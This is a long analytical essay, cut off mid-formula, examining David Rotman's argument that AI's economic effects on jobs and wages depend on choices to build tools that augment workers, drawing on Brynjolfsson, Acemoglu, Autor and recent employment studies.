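# David Rotman's case for steering AI toward helping workers and sharing the gains

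## David Rotman and the claim that AI's economic effects are a matter of choice

David Rotman is a science and business journalist who writes about how new technologies affect jobs, wages and economic growth. According to his biography at MIT Technology Review, he joined the magazine in January 1998 as a senior editor covering nanotechnology, was its editor from 2005 to 2018, and is now editor at large. His articles there between 2018 and 2020 cover the end of Moore's Law (the steady shrinking of transistors that made computing cheap), the social cost of carbon, aging populations and AI as a tool for invention. In much of this work, he asks whether a technology will make a society richer and who will get the money.

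Rotman argues that AI's economic effects depend on decisions by companies and governments. He is a reporter, and most of the economics in his essays comes from people he interviews, including Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies how firms use information technology, and the MIT economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu. Rotman endorses some of their views and only reports others.

### Some terms from economics

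Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Its growth is the main source of rising living standards, and small differences in the growth rate compound. An economy that produces $100 of goods and services per hour of work would produce about $128 per hour after 25 years of 1% annual growth, or about $209 at 3%. Output per hour would double in about 70 years at 1% and about 23 years at 3%.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. Economists usually credit it to technology and better methods. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, while hours worked grow 1% and the stock of machines, buildings and software grows 3%. Labor productivity has risen about 2%. If workers earn two thirds of national income and owners of capital one third, the extra hours account for two thirds of 1% and the extra capital for one third of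 3%, or about 1.7% together. The remaining 1.3% is TFP growth.

Automation means using a machine to do a task that a worker did. Augmentation means using a machine to let a worker do a task better or do something new. New tasks are kinds of paid work that a technology made possible. All three definitions concern tasks rather than whole jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) uses that distinction to argue that AI may take over many of the tasks within a job without eliminating the job.

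Automation can also create work indirectly. Autor (2021) explains that higher productivity raises total income, and people spend much of that income on larger houses, more travel and better healthcare, which creates work for those who supply them. New industries also appear, such as television networks and solar energy, where nobody worked a century ago. Neither process guarantees that the person who lost the old job gets the new one, or that it pays as well.

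### From lost jobs to a choice of technology

In June 2013 Rotman published *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (MIT Technology Review, 2013), the first of three linked articles listed together in the University of British Columbia blog post *Who will own the robots?* The title is blunter than the article, which mostly reports the views of Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT, who believed that technology had been destroying jobs faster than it created them. Brynjolfsson's main evidence was a chart of US productivity and employment. The two rose together for years after the Second World War, but from 2000 productivity kept climbing while employment sagged. The two researchers called the gap the "great decoupling."

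Rotman then turned to labor economists who doubted the explanation. Richard Freeman of Harvard said that no one really knew the cause, because it is very hard to separate the effects of technology from other changes in an economy. Autor doubted that computers were responsible or that productivity had risen as strongly as the chart implied. He said computers had reduced middle-paying work by taking over bookkeeping, clerical and repetitive factory tasks, while jobs grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Lawrence Katz, also of Harvard, knew of no historical case in which such shifts had reduced the number of jobs over an extended period, but he allowed that digital technology might be different.

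Rotman's conclusion was narrower than the title. He found it "hard to ignore their warning" that technology was widening the income gap, and wrote that even an ordinary transition would be extremely painful for many workers. (MIT Technology Review's (2013) press release for the issue omitted "their warning" from the quotation, so a view Rotman was reporting looked like his own finding.) He drew from Katz the lesson that painful long-term consequences "do not follow inevitably from technological changes." Katz's evidence was the spread of secondary education in the early 1900s, which reached many Americans just as farm jobs were disappearing. Educated workers went on to find jobs in industry.

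Rob Atkinson wrote a rebuttal, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, announced in *Stop Saying Robots Are Destroying Jobs* (2013). He argued that technology had never caused a net loss of jobs and never would. Katz had told Rotman much the same thing about the past, but no historical record can establish Atkinson's claim about the future.

By the third article, "Who Will Own the Robots?" (MIT Technology Review, June 2015), Rotman had turned to ownership. In its closing paragraph, reproduced in Residua's blog post *WHO WILL OWN THE ROBOTS?* (2015), he wrote that whoever owns the capital will benefit as robots and AI "inevitably replace many jobs." But he added that machines are tools, and that if more people owned them, most people could use them to increase both their earnings and their leisure. Freeman's *Who owns the robots rules the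 world* (IZA World of Labor, 2015) reached a similar conclusion, that workers need to own part of the capital that substitutes for them. By writing "inevitably," Rotman took the replacement of workers as given in 2015 and left open only who would collect the proceeds.

Rotman's January 2024 essay in MIT Technology Review, "People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs. We've been here before," revisits "The Bogey of Technological Unemployment," an article that Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT from 1930 to 1948, wrote for the magazine's December 1938 issue. US unemployment was then around 20%, as Rotman noted when he introduced his essay in an edition of Rhiannon Williams's newsletter with the same title (2024). The figures gave some basis for the fear that technology was taking jobs. In a study of technology in that decade, Fledderus and Van Kleek describe a recovery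 after 1933 in which employment lagged behind production, so that many industries needed fewer workers for the same output.

Compton wrote that technological unemployment "is a myth" for "industry as a whole," because technology had created new industries and, by lowering production costs, had made goods affordable to far more buyers. But he said it could still be "a very serious social problem" for particular people, such as those in a town whose mill has shut down or in a craft that a new method has replaced.

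Rotman's subheading calls Compton "still right," but he qualifies that judgment in the essay. He writes that by early 2017 Compton's optimism clearly needed rethinking, because industrial robots had eliminated many well-paying manufacturing jobs in places like the Rust Belt. On the optimistic side, he cites a calculation by Autor and collaborators that 60% of employment in 2018 was in types of jobs that did not exist before 1940. He is dismissive of Elon Musk's prediction that nobody will need a job. According to a summary by the news aggregator Best of AI (2024), Rotman concludes that the future of work under AI is a choice, and that the companies building the technology bear some responsibility for what happens to workers.

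Over those eleven years Rotman kept the distinction between the total number of jobs and what happens to particular workers, along with Katz's lesson that the damage is avoidable, but he worried much less about the total. The proposed remedy changed more. In 2013 Rotman reported Brynjolfsson's suggestion to invest in training and education so that workers could keep up with the machines. In 2015 Rotman wanted wider ownership of the machines. By 2024 he was discussing what kind of machines to build, since companies could build AI that expands what workers can do.

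### The case in four premises

Put as an argument, the position runs as follows.

1. The direction of AI is not fixed. The same advances can go into products that replace workers or into products that help them.
2. Broad prosperity comes mainly from augmentation and new tasks.
3. Markets and the dominant companies will not deliver these unaided.
4. Public policy and company decisions can change the outcome.

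Steering AI depends on the first premise, that it can develop in more than one direction. If it can't, governments can still tax the winners or spread ownership, which was roughly Rotman's position in 2015, but they can't steer the technology. The second premise gives them a reason to steer it. Brynjolfsson warns that a society that ignores this premise can fall into a "Turing Trap," in which human-like AI replaces workers, who then lose the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

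### Is the direction of AI open?

The fullest historical defense of the first premise is *Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt that MIT's business school published, argues that corporate power has pushed digital technology too far toward automation, surveillance, data collection and advertising. Acemoglu and Johnson object to this "unbalanced portfolio" of inventions, but they do not want to block automation, which is as old as industry. Developers could, for instance, build classroom software that shows a teacher in real time where each student is struggling, which would give the teacher new and useful things to do.

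Their main historical example is the English cotton industry, and Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* gives figures for it. Spinning machines arrived in the 1770s and displaced people who spun yarn at home. Many of them moved into weaving, which was booming because yarn had become cheap. The power loom arrived about a generation later and produced more than 10 to 20 handweavers could. It was too big for a cottage and created relatively few factory jobs. Handloom weavers in the cotton industry averaged 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820. Factory workers kept their jobs but saw little real wage growth between 1806 and 1835. The economist David Ricardo had told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labor, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that machinery could make workers redundant and worse off.

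This is strong evidence that the gains from a new machine don't reach everyone automatically, but weaker evidence that anybody chose the machine. The spinners did better than the weavers because they could move into a neighboring trade, which no inventor or minister had arranged. Parliament later gave seats to industrial cities such as Manchester in 1832, passed a Factory Act with inspections in 1833, and repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive, in the 1840s. These reforms changed the conditions under which people lived and worked with the loom, but not the loom itself. The story of the weavers therefore fits Rotman's 2015 position, that a society decides who benefits, better than it fits the first premise.

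Energy is the better precedent, and Acemoglu and Johnson also use it. Government regulation and incentives, together with public pressure, shifted invention toward cleaner sources of power. The comparison is limited because officials can measure a power station's carbon emissions but have no equally good way to measure whether software augments its users or is a step toward replacing them, and it often does both.

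The most serious objection to the first premise is that competition determines how firms use AI. Neil Thompson, who works on the economics of AI at MIT, says in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026) that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, whatever a demonstration suggests it can do. A firm that keeps people on tasks that software does more cheaply has higher costs than its rivals, and sooner or later it copies them or shrinks. A country that holds its firms back loses business to countries that don't. On this view, a manager can choose augmentation only until a competitor cuts prices, and can no more protect workers alone than one mill owner could have saved the handloom weavers.

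That seems largely right for a single firm buying AI in a crowded market. It is much less convincing for the firms that develop AI. Competition among buyers affects which of the available products succeed, but someone first has to decide which products to make. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a few large technology companies make most of those decisions, and competition hardly constrains companies with that much market power. Whether AI is cheaper than a person also depends on taxes, wages, and which problems researchers have spent the last ten years trying to solve.

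Even ordinary firms have some discretion over wages and labor costs. Acemoglu and Johnson report that managers with business-school educations tend to cut both, and they attribute this to the doctrine that a company's only purpose is profit. If competition dictated every such decision, a manager's education should not affect it.

The objection about rivalry between countries is harder to answer, and the excerpt from *Power and Progress* doesn't really answer it. One partial reply is that redirecting research need not slow it down. Another is that much of the work at stake, such as teaching and nursing, faces little foreign competition, and governments pay for much of it. The objection still largely holds for industries that sell across borders.

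In a contribution to *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024), Adam Thierer points to forecasts of AI job losses that were later revised and to occupations that grew unexpectedly. He concludes that flexible training is more likely to work than rigid government programs. One can accept that the direction of AI is open and still doubt that anyone knows which direction to choose. Acemoglu and Johnson partly agree. They say that bureaucrats are not going to design algorithms, and they want many different strategies for innovation instead of a few companies' plans. This modest kind of steering withstands Thierer's criticism better than a detailed industrial plan would.

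The last difficulty is technical. Augmentation that depends only on what machines can't yet do will last only until they can do it. In his 2013 essay, Rotman described a visit to Kiva Systems, whose robots carried shelves of goods to human packers. A warehouse with the robots could handle up to four times as many orders, and Kiva's founder doubted that they had put many people out of work. The arrangement resembled augmentation because people were still better than robots at packing, and nothing suggests that Kiva had set out to preserve their jobs. John Leonard, an MIT roboticist, told Rotman that robots would not replace people on a massive scale in his lifetime, and added, "The semiautonomous taxi will still have a driver." Self-driving taxis now carry passengers without one.

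Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Knowable Magazine that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to perform any cognitive task, might leave few economic roles that only people can fill. He expects that this could displace many workers and significantly lower wages unless governments intervene, perhaps eventually with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every citizen. In such an economy, there would be little opportunity to choose AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, and the important question would be the one in the title of Rotman's 2015 article, "Who Will Own the Robots?"

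## Replacing workers or extending what they can do

Rotman argues for the second premise, that broad prosperity comes mainly from augmentation and new tasks, in *How to solve AI's inequality problem*, which MIT Technology Review published in April 2022. He starts from "a troubling puzzle." Digital technologies were changing how people lived and worked, yet productivity growth had been sluggish in many countries since at least the mid-2000s, and income inequality was getting worse. He offers Brynjolfsson's explanation that researchers and businesses have concentrated on machines that imitate people, which too often replace workers when different machines could have let them do something new.

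Rotman overstates one of Brynjolfsson's claims. He writes that Brynjolfsson calls the emphasis on automation over augmentation the "single biggest explanation" for the rise of billionaires while many Americans' real wages fell. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson names "changes in technology deployment" as the biggest explanation. That is a broader category, which would include computers that made well-educated workers more productive and did little for anyone else.

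Replacing workers also explains the inequality better than it explains the slow growth, since a machine that does a job more cheaply should raise productivity. Acemoglu's answer, reported by Fortune (2026), is that automation brings large gains only when the machine is much cheaper or better than the person. If the saving is small, or the cost of fitting the machine into the business cancels it out, a country can automate a lot of work for very little extra output.

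### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by asking whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks AI researchers have pursued that goal ever since, and that it leads to a trap.

Brynjolfsson's argument starts with bargaining power. Much of what workers know exists only in their heads. An employer can't buy that knowledge outright or give it to someone else, so an employer who needs it has to keep the worker. He draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls an indispensable asset gets more of the income and more say in decisions. Once software contains the same knowledge, a company can own it, copy it and move it, so the threat to leave gives the worker much less bargaining power.

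Concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, and people whose work nobody needs have little power to resist. The output of a fully automated economy could in principle be shared widely, but the recipients would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners reneged once they had the power.

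Technologies that complement workers, by contrast, make them more valuable to employers. A builder will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and still needs the worker. Jet engines let a pilot fly far more passenger-miles in an hour, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose. Brynjolfsson also points out that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and takes this as a sign that augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of two centuries. That inference is loose, because automation can also raise wages by making goods cheap and creating work in neighboring trades, as spinning machines once did for weavers.

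If augmentation is so valuable, why would anybody choose substitution? For researchers, copying a human ability is a convenient project. They know that it is possible, because people already do it, and a professor can hand it to a graduate student without first having to think up a task that nobody has ever done. Philosophers also kept listing things that computers would never do, and each list was a challenge. For executives, swapping a machine into an existing task requires little reorganization and is easy to measure. Labor is the biggest item in almost every company's budget, and managers often find it easier to cut costs than to find new customers. (Brynjolfsson blames policymakers as well, mainly for taxing labor more heavily than capital.)

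He thinks all of them are pursuing the less valuable goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, from herding sheep to making clay pots, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and very cheap pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since has come from goods and services that did not exist then.

### Two early experiments

The first good measurements of generative AI at work came in 2023. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email, which took 20 to 30 minutes each. They were paid a base amount plus a bonus that depended on quality. Between the two tasks, a randomly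 chosen half signed up for ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and could use it on the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to go through a sign-up. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

The time taken fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%. People who had done badly on the first task gained the most. They wrote better and faster, while the strongest writers only got faster.

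In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people did more with ChatGPT than without it, but they added almost nothing to its output. A third of the treatment group handed in ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who edited stayed active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and the time they spent had no relation to their grade. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that graders also marked. Noy and Zhang say it isn't obvious whether their results point to displacement or augmentation, though they expect the technology to complement people more in real jobs. The experimental tasks suited the chatbot unusually well because, as Winn (2023) explains in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, they required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company or customer.

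Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied real work at a software technical-support call center. An AI assistant suggested replies in real time, which agents could ignore. Productivity rose 14%, the figure that *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) cites, and about 35% among novices, while the best agents gained little. The novices also seem to have learned from the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before during outages, when they had to work without it. This looks much more like augmentation than pasting in a press release does.

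Later studies mostly confirm that weaker workers gain, but they complicate the other early findings. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Service got faster and customers gave higher ratings, but they were no less likely to come back within three days with the same problem. For the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents handled several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant, which suggests that it disrupted routines that had worked well.

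*When the Scaffold Stays On* also reviews studies in which programmers finished a task 55.8% faster with an AI coding assistant, but consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to get the right answer. The gains also shrink when researchers look at a whole working week instead of one suitable task. Chatbot users in eleven Danish occupations reported in 2024 that they saved about 2.8% of their working hours, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). These numbers come from particular tools and dates, and the models of 2023 and 2024 were far weaker than those of late 2026.

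### When a more productive worker costs a colleague's job

We can't tell from these experiments how many workers an employer will want afterwards. Suppose a call center has 100 agents, and an assistant makes each of them 14% more productive. If customers bring the same number of problems as before, the company needs only 100 ÷ 1.14, or about 88 agents, so about 12 people lose their jobs even though the assistant helps the agents who remain.

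Demand may grow, though. Suppose labor is the only cost and the company passes the whole saving on to its customers, so the price of handling a problem falls by a factor of 1.14. The increase in purchases depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Purchases grow by a factor of 1.14^*e*, and each agent handles 1.14 times as many problems, so employment becomes 100 × 1.14^(*e*−1).

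| Price elasticity of demand (*e*) | Problems handled (100 before) | Agents employed (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed demand) | 100 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 107 | 94 |
| 1 | 114 | 100 |
| 2 | 130 | 114 |

The same tool with the same effect on each worker can destroy twelve jobs or create fourteen, depending on demand. The pilots did well because demand for flights was very elastic. Noy and Zhang think demand for programming might grow massively if programming became cheap, but they are less sure about advertising.

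The assumptions favor workers. If labor is only half of the company's costs, the price falls by about 6% instead of 12%, and even at an elasticity of 2 employment stays at about 100. If the company keeps the saving as profit, demand doesn't grow and employment is again 88.

It is also hard to judge a technology by whether it is labeled augmentation or automation. If the company replaced the assistant with a chatbot that answered 12% of the problems by itself and left the agents as productive as they were before the assistant, it would again need about 88 agents for a fixed workload. The assistant is augmentation and the chatbot is automation, but they reduce the headcount by nearly the same amount. The headcount doesn't show the difference Brynjolfsson cares about, which is whether the company could do without its agents altogether.

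### Automation that helps other workers

In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating one person's task can augment another person's work, so an engineer's intention to replace or assist people is a weak predictor of who will gain.

Their best example is the London taxi. Drivers used to study for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Free phone maps now find the routes, which clearly automates a human skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the maps, together with dispatch apps, let almost anyone with a car do the job. The US had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. AI that diagnoses illness might likewise hurt doctors but help the 3 million registered nurses in the US by letting them do more of what they are good at.

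In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, whether automation helps workers depends largely on how rare the automated skill is. A firm needs two tasks done, one that only skilled workers can do well and one that anybody can do. Splitting the job between people is inefficient, so firms hire only skilled workers, and everybody else earns a low income elsewhere. Once AI takes over the skilled task, firms can hire everyone for the other one. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two unskilled workers for each skilled one, splitting the job wastes 40% of output, AI costs a fifth of what is left, and an unskilled worker earns 0.6 elsewhere. A skilled worker who could earn up to 1 before now gets 0.96, while an unskilled worker's pay rises from 0.6 to 0.96. If everybody already had the skill, automation would only cut pay from 1 to 0.96, which is the Turing Trap. The better outcome also requires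 firms to compete for workers, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains.

Conversely, personal computers and the internet were augmentation because they did things that no human could do, but they mostly augmented well-educated people, and inequality rose.

This objection defeats any simple rule that augmentation is good for workers and automation is bad. Brynjolfsson himself admits in a note that telling complements from substitutes "can be trickier in practice" than in theory. But the taxi example is weaker than it looks, because a count of Uber drivers doesn't measure their hours or pay, and the task the maps left to them, driving, is one that self-driving taxis can now do.

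Whether a technology creates new tasks is probably a better test than whether it augments workers. In slides for President Biden's science advisers, Acemoglu (2023) wrote that the problem was that digital technologies had not created new tasks for the people they displaced, not that they had automated work. He told Fortune much the same three years later and gave podcasts as an example, saying they had greatly expanded the demand for news. As the elasticity example shows, a worker who gets better at an existing task depends on customers wanting more of the same thing. Demand for an existing product such as clay pots is limited, while a new product creates demand of its own.

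This test works best in hindsight. Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* points out that it is very hard to imagine what new tasks a technology might create. Historians can count the occupations that did not exist in 1940, but officials deciding which software to support this year can't yet count the ones it might create.

### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed US evidence comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample grew about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

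Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed.

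The study also comes closest to testing the second premise directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched occupations to data Anthropic publishes on whether people use its AI model, Claude, to hand over a task or to get help with one. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over, and was flat or rising where they mainly got help. In a regression that included both kinds of use and overall use, a one standard deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for the youngest group. More use for getting help was associated with small gains, which were clear only for workers over 40.

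This is what Brynjolfsson's theory predicts, but there are good reasons to treat the evidence with caution. Conversations with one company's chatbot are an imperfect guide to how an occupation uses AI, and in later releases of the data the pattern for complementary use is mixed. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 18 percentage points below that in the least exposed fifth. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for education halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education might be the real cause, or AI might be having its effect through education, since it is good at what people learn from textbooks. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. In their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement,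 but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers call the results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much AI is responsible for.

The payroll data can be reconciled with the call center results, where novices benefited most. A tool that quickly brings beginners up to standard helps those who have jobs, but their employer may need fewer of them. The employer may also see less reason to train new ones if software can do the simple work that used to justify hiring them.

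The pattern in France looks similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Contract terminations have also fallen, and firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the study's figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. French firms anticipate a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, according to the Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*.

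Evidence from Canada fits less easily with the US and French findings. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026 in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline." Hiring of young people had also fallen there in jobs with little exposure to AI. An ordinary hiring slump could produce that, because people entering the labor market suffer most when employers stop recruiting. A slump alone doesn't easily explain why the US and French declines are larger in exposed occupations, but it may well account for part of those declines.

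### If AI can do most tasks

In 2022, Brynjolfsson was optimistic about augmentation partly because machines could do so little. He wrote that AI might read a mammogram better than a radiologist but couldn't do the other 26 tasks in the job. A 2018 study he had worked on looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do everything. Such limits may not last.

Elastic demand can protect jobs even against enormous gains in productivity, as long as each problem still needs a little of somebody's time. If AI makes the call-center agents ten times as productive, then under the same generous assumptions the company needs 32 agents with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1,000 with an elasticity of 2. But once AI can handle a problem with no human at all, at lower cost, the extra demand goes to software and no longer protects the agents' jobs.

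Forecasts of when this might happen differ widely. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next," a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produced AI better than any human expert at about 20%.

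If Patel's forecast is right, a program to redirect AI research would have only a few years to help workers before there was little human expertise left to complement. It would have well over a decade on Erdil's median estimate, which is long enough to matter for many careers. The Turing Trap is no less of a worry on either timeline. If Brynjolfsson is right about bargaining power, workers have a better chance of securing a lasting share of the gains, whether through wages, ownership or taxes, while employers still need them.

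## Why Rotman doubts that markets and big technology companies will spread the gains

Rotman's third premise is that markets and the dominant companies won't build enough AI tools that help workers do new things on their own initiative, even though such tools could be very profitable. In essays from 2016 to 2025 he gives two reasons, which he doesn't always distinguish. The first is that a few companies may control AI and keep most of the money. The second is that they may neglect large parts of the economy, such as manufacturing and health care, where faster productivity growth would do the most for living standards. Either could happen without the other. A monopolist could make excellent software for factories and keep the profits. Many start-ups could also share the market evenly but still neglect those industries because they all sell coding assistants.

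### Control by a few companies

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rotman's *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy* described a "gold rush" in which companies could see how to cash in, while the effect on workers was "far less obvious." He cited Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, on who would control the technology. She worried that the companies that already dominated the digital world would dominate large language models too, because the computing costs so much that few others could compete. Coyle (2023) had warned a month earlier of a market dominated by "a handful of giant private companies," and she repeated the point about resources that August in The Japan Times (2023).

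Spending since then supports Coyle's point about cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%..." (2026). They plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). Hardly any other company can spend that much. Coyle was less right about which companies would lead. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the three companies with the strongest public models in late 2026. Neither was a giant when ChatGPT came out, though both rent much of their computing power from companies that were.

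The best evidence against concentration is the supply of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models. Businesses can switch to them if a closed model is too expensive, which limits what the leading companies can charge for anything but their models' newest abilities. But this supply is fragile. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if US rules completely cut off its access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (November 2026).

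A few companies dominate the development of the most advanced AI, but they have much less control over AI that is six months or a year old. That weaker control should push some of the gains toward customers, but it does less to limit these companies' power to decide what problems the best models are built to solve.

### The industries that technology passed over

Rotman was already complaining about neglected industries in 2016. *Dear Silicon Valley: Forget Flying Cars, Give Us Economic Growth*, published in MIT Technology Review, begins at X, the laboratory where Google's parent company was working on driverless cars, internet balloons and flying wind turbines. Rotman contrasts these projects with a sluggish economy. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, had calculated that US productivity grew 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, compared with 2.8% in the decade before. Without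 the slowdown, output in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 for every American.

Rotman wrote that "no one really knows the reason" for the slowdown. Perhaps the great inventions had already been made, or perhaps the statistics missed the value of free services such as YouTube, though he thought that effect was far too small to explain it. He found it more plausible that companies were struggling to use digital technology to make real changes in the largest industries.

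Rotman's best numbers came from Michael Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Mandel divided the economy into "physical" industries, such as manufacturing and health care, and "digital" ones, such as finance and business services. The physical industries made up 80% of the economy but only 35% of investment in information technology. Their productivity grew 0.9% a year, compared with 2.8% in the digital industries. Weighting the two rates by size gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.8, or about 1.3%, which matches Syverson's figure for the whole country. So an extra percentage point of growth in the physical industries would add 0.8 points to the national rate, compared with only 0.2 for the digital industries.

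But the same figures aren't evidence that anyone neglected the physical industries. Hospitals may buy less software because it is less useful to them. Autor told Rotman something similar about energy, that a Tesla's batteries are expensive and heavy no matter how much computing power the car has. Brynjolfsson told him that companies were finding the necessary changes slow and costly. So in 2016 Rotman was mostly describing a hard problem, and he put more of the blame on the technology companies later.

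### The missing factory data

"How to fine-tune AI for prosperity," Rotman's August 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, uses manufacturing to explain how AI can fail to reach an industry that needs it. The most capable systems are foundation models, large models that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Most of the training data comes from the internet, which contains very little about what happens inside a particular factory. Manufacturers have that information, but it is proprietary and they don't want competitors to see it. Without it, the models were too imprecise for factory work, which gave manufacturers little reason to share the data that would have improved them.

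A market can get stuck this way even when everyone would gain from a solution. Suppose a useful model needs records from fifty manufacturers, sharing them exposes each manufacturer to $100,000 of risk, and a working model would be worth $1 million to each. If all fifty share, each comes out $900,000 ahead. But the first to share takes on $100,000 of risk and still doesn't have a working model.

Rotman holds the AI companies responsible for this, even though the manufacturers are the ones withholding data. He explains why most directly in *The State of AI*, a December 2025 exchange with Richard Waters of the Financial Times (Waters and Rotman, 2025). He says it is easy to blame bad business practices and poorly trained workers, but more useful to ask how developers could train AI to make nurses, teachers and factory workers better at their jobs. For instance, a worker might photograph a fault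 on the factory floor and ask an AI agent for advice. In his view, the big technology companies "aren't really interested in solving such mundane tasks."

Rotman offers little evidence for that claim about motives. The data problem is a better reason to place the responsibility on AI companies, because they are best able to make the first move. No single manufacturer can build a foundation model, but a large AI company could pay for data, guarantee its secrecy, and lose money on early versions until they were good enough to attract more customers.

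An economist might reply that physical industries are an enormous market, and that if the big companies ignore it, someone else will profit by serving it. Open-weight models make this easier than it was in 2024, because a manufacturer can run one on its own computers and adapt it to its own records without sharing its data. But the manufacturer would still have only its own data to work with, and it would need engineers whom a small machine shop can't afford.

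Health care, another sector Rotman worries about, no longer looks neglected overall. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of Census Bureau surveys by the consultancy Kent Applied, found that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, compared with 24.6% of all US employers. But nursing and residential care facilities used it at only about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. The surveys count clinics that use AI only for billing, so even the higher rate may reflect little change in how nurses work.

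### Acemoglu's small number

Rotman relies on Acemoglu's estimate that generative AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by a total of only about 0.6% over ten years. FT Alphaville, a Financial Times blog, compared Acemoglu's paper with a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would raise annual global GDP by 7% over a decade. GDP is a broader measure than TFP, but that explains little of the difference.

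The paper, "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), uses a standard result in economics. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain is roughly

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

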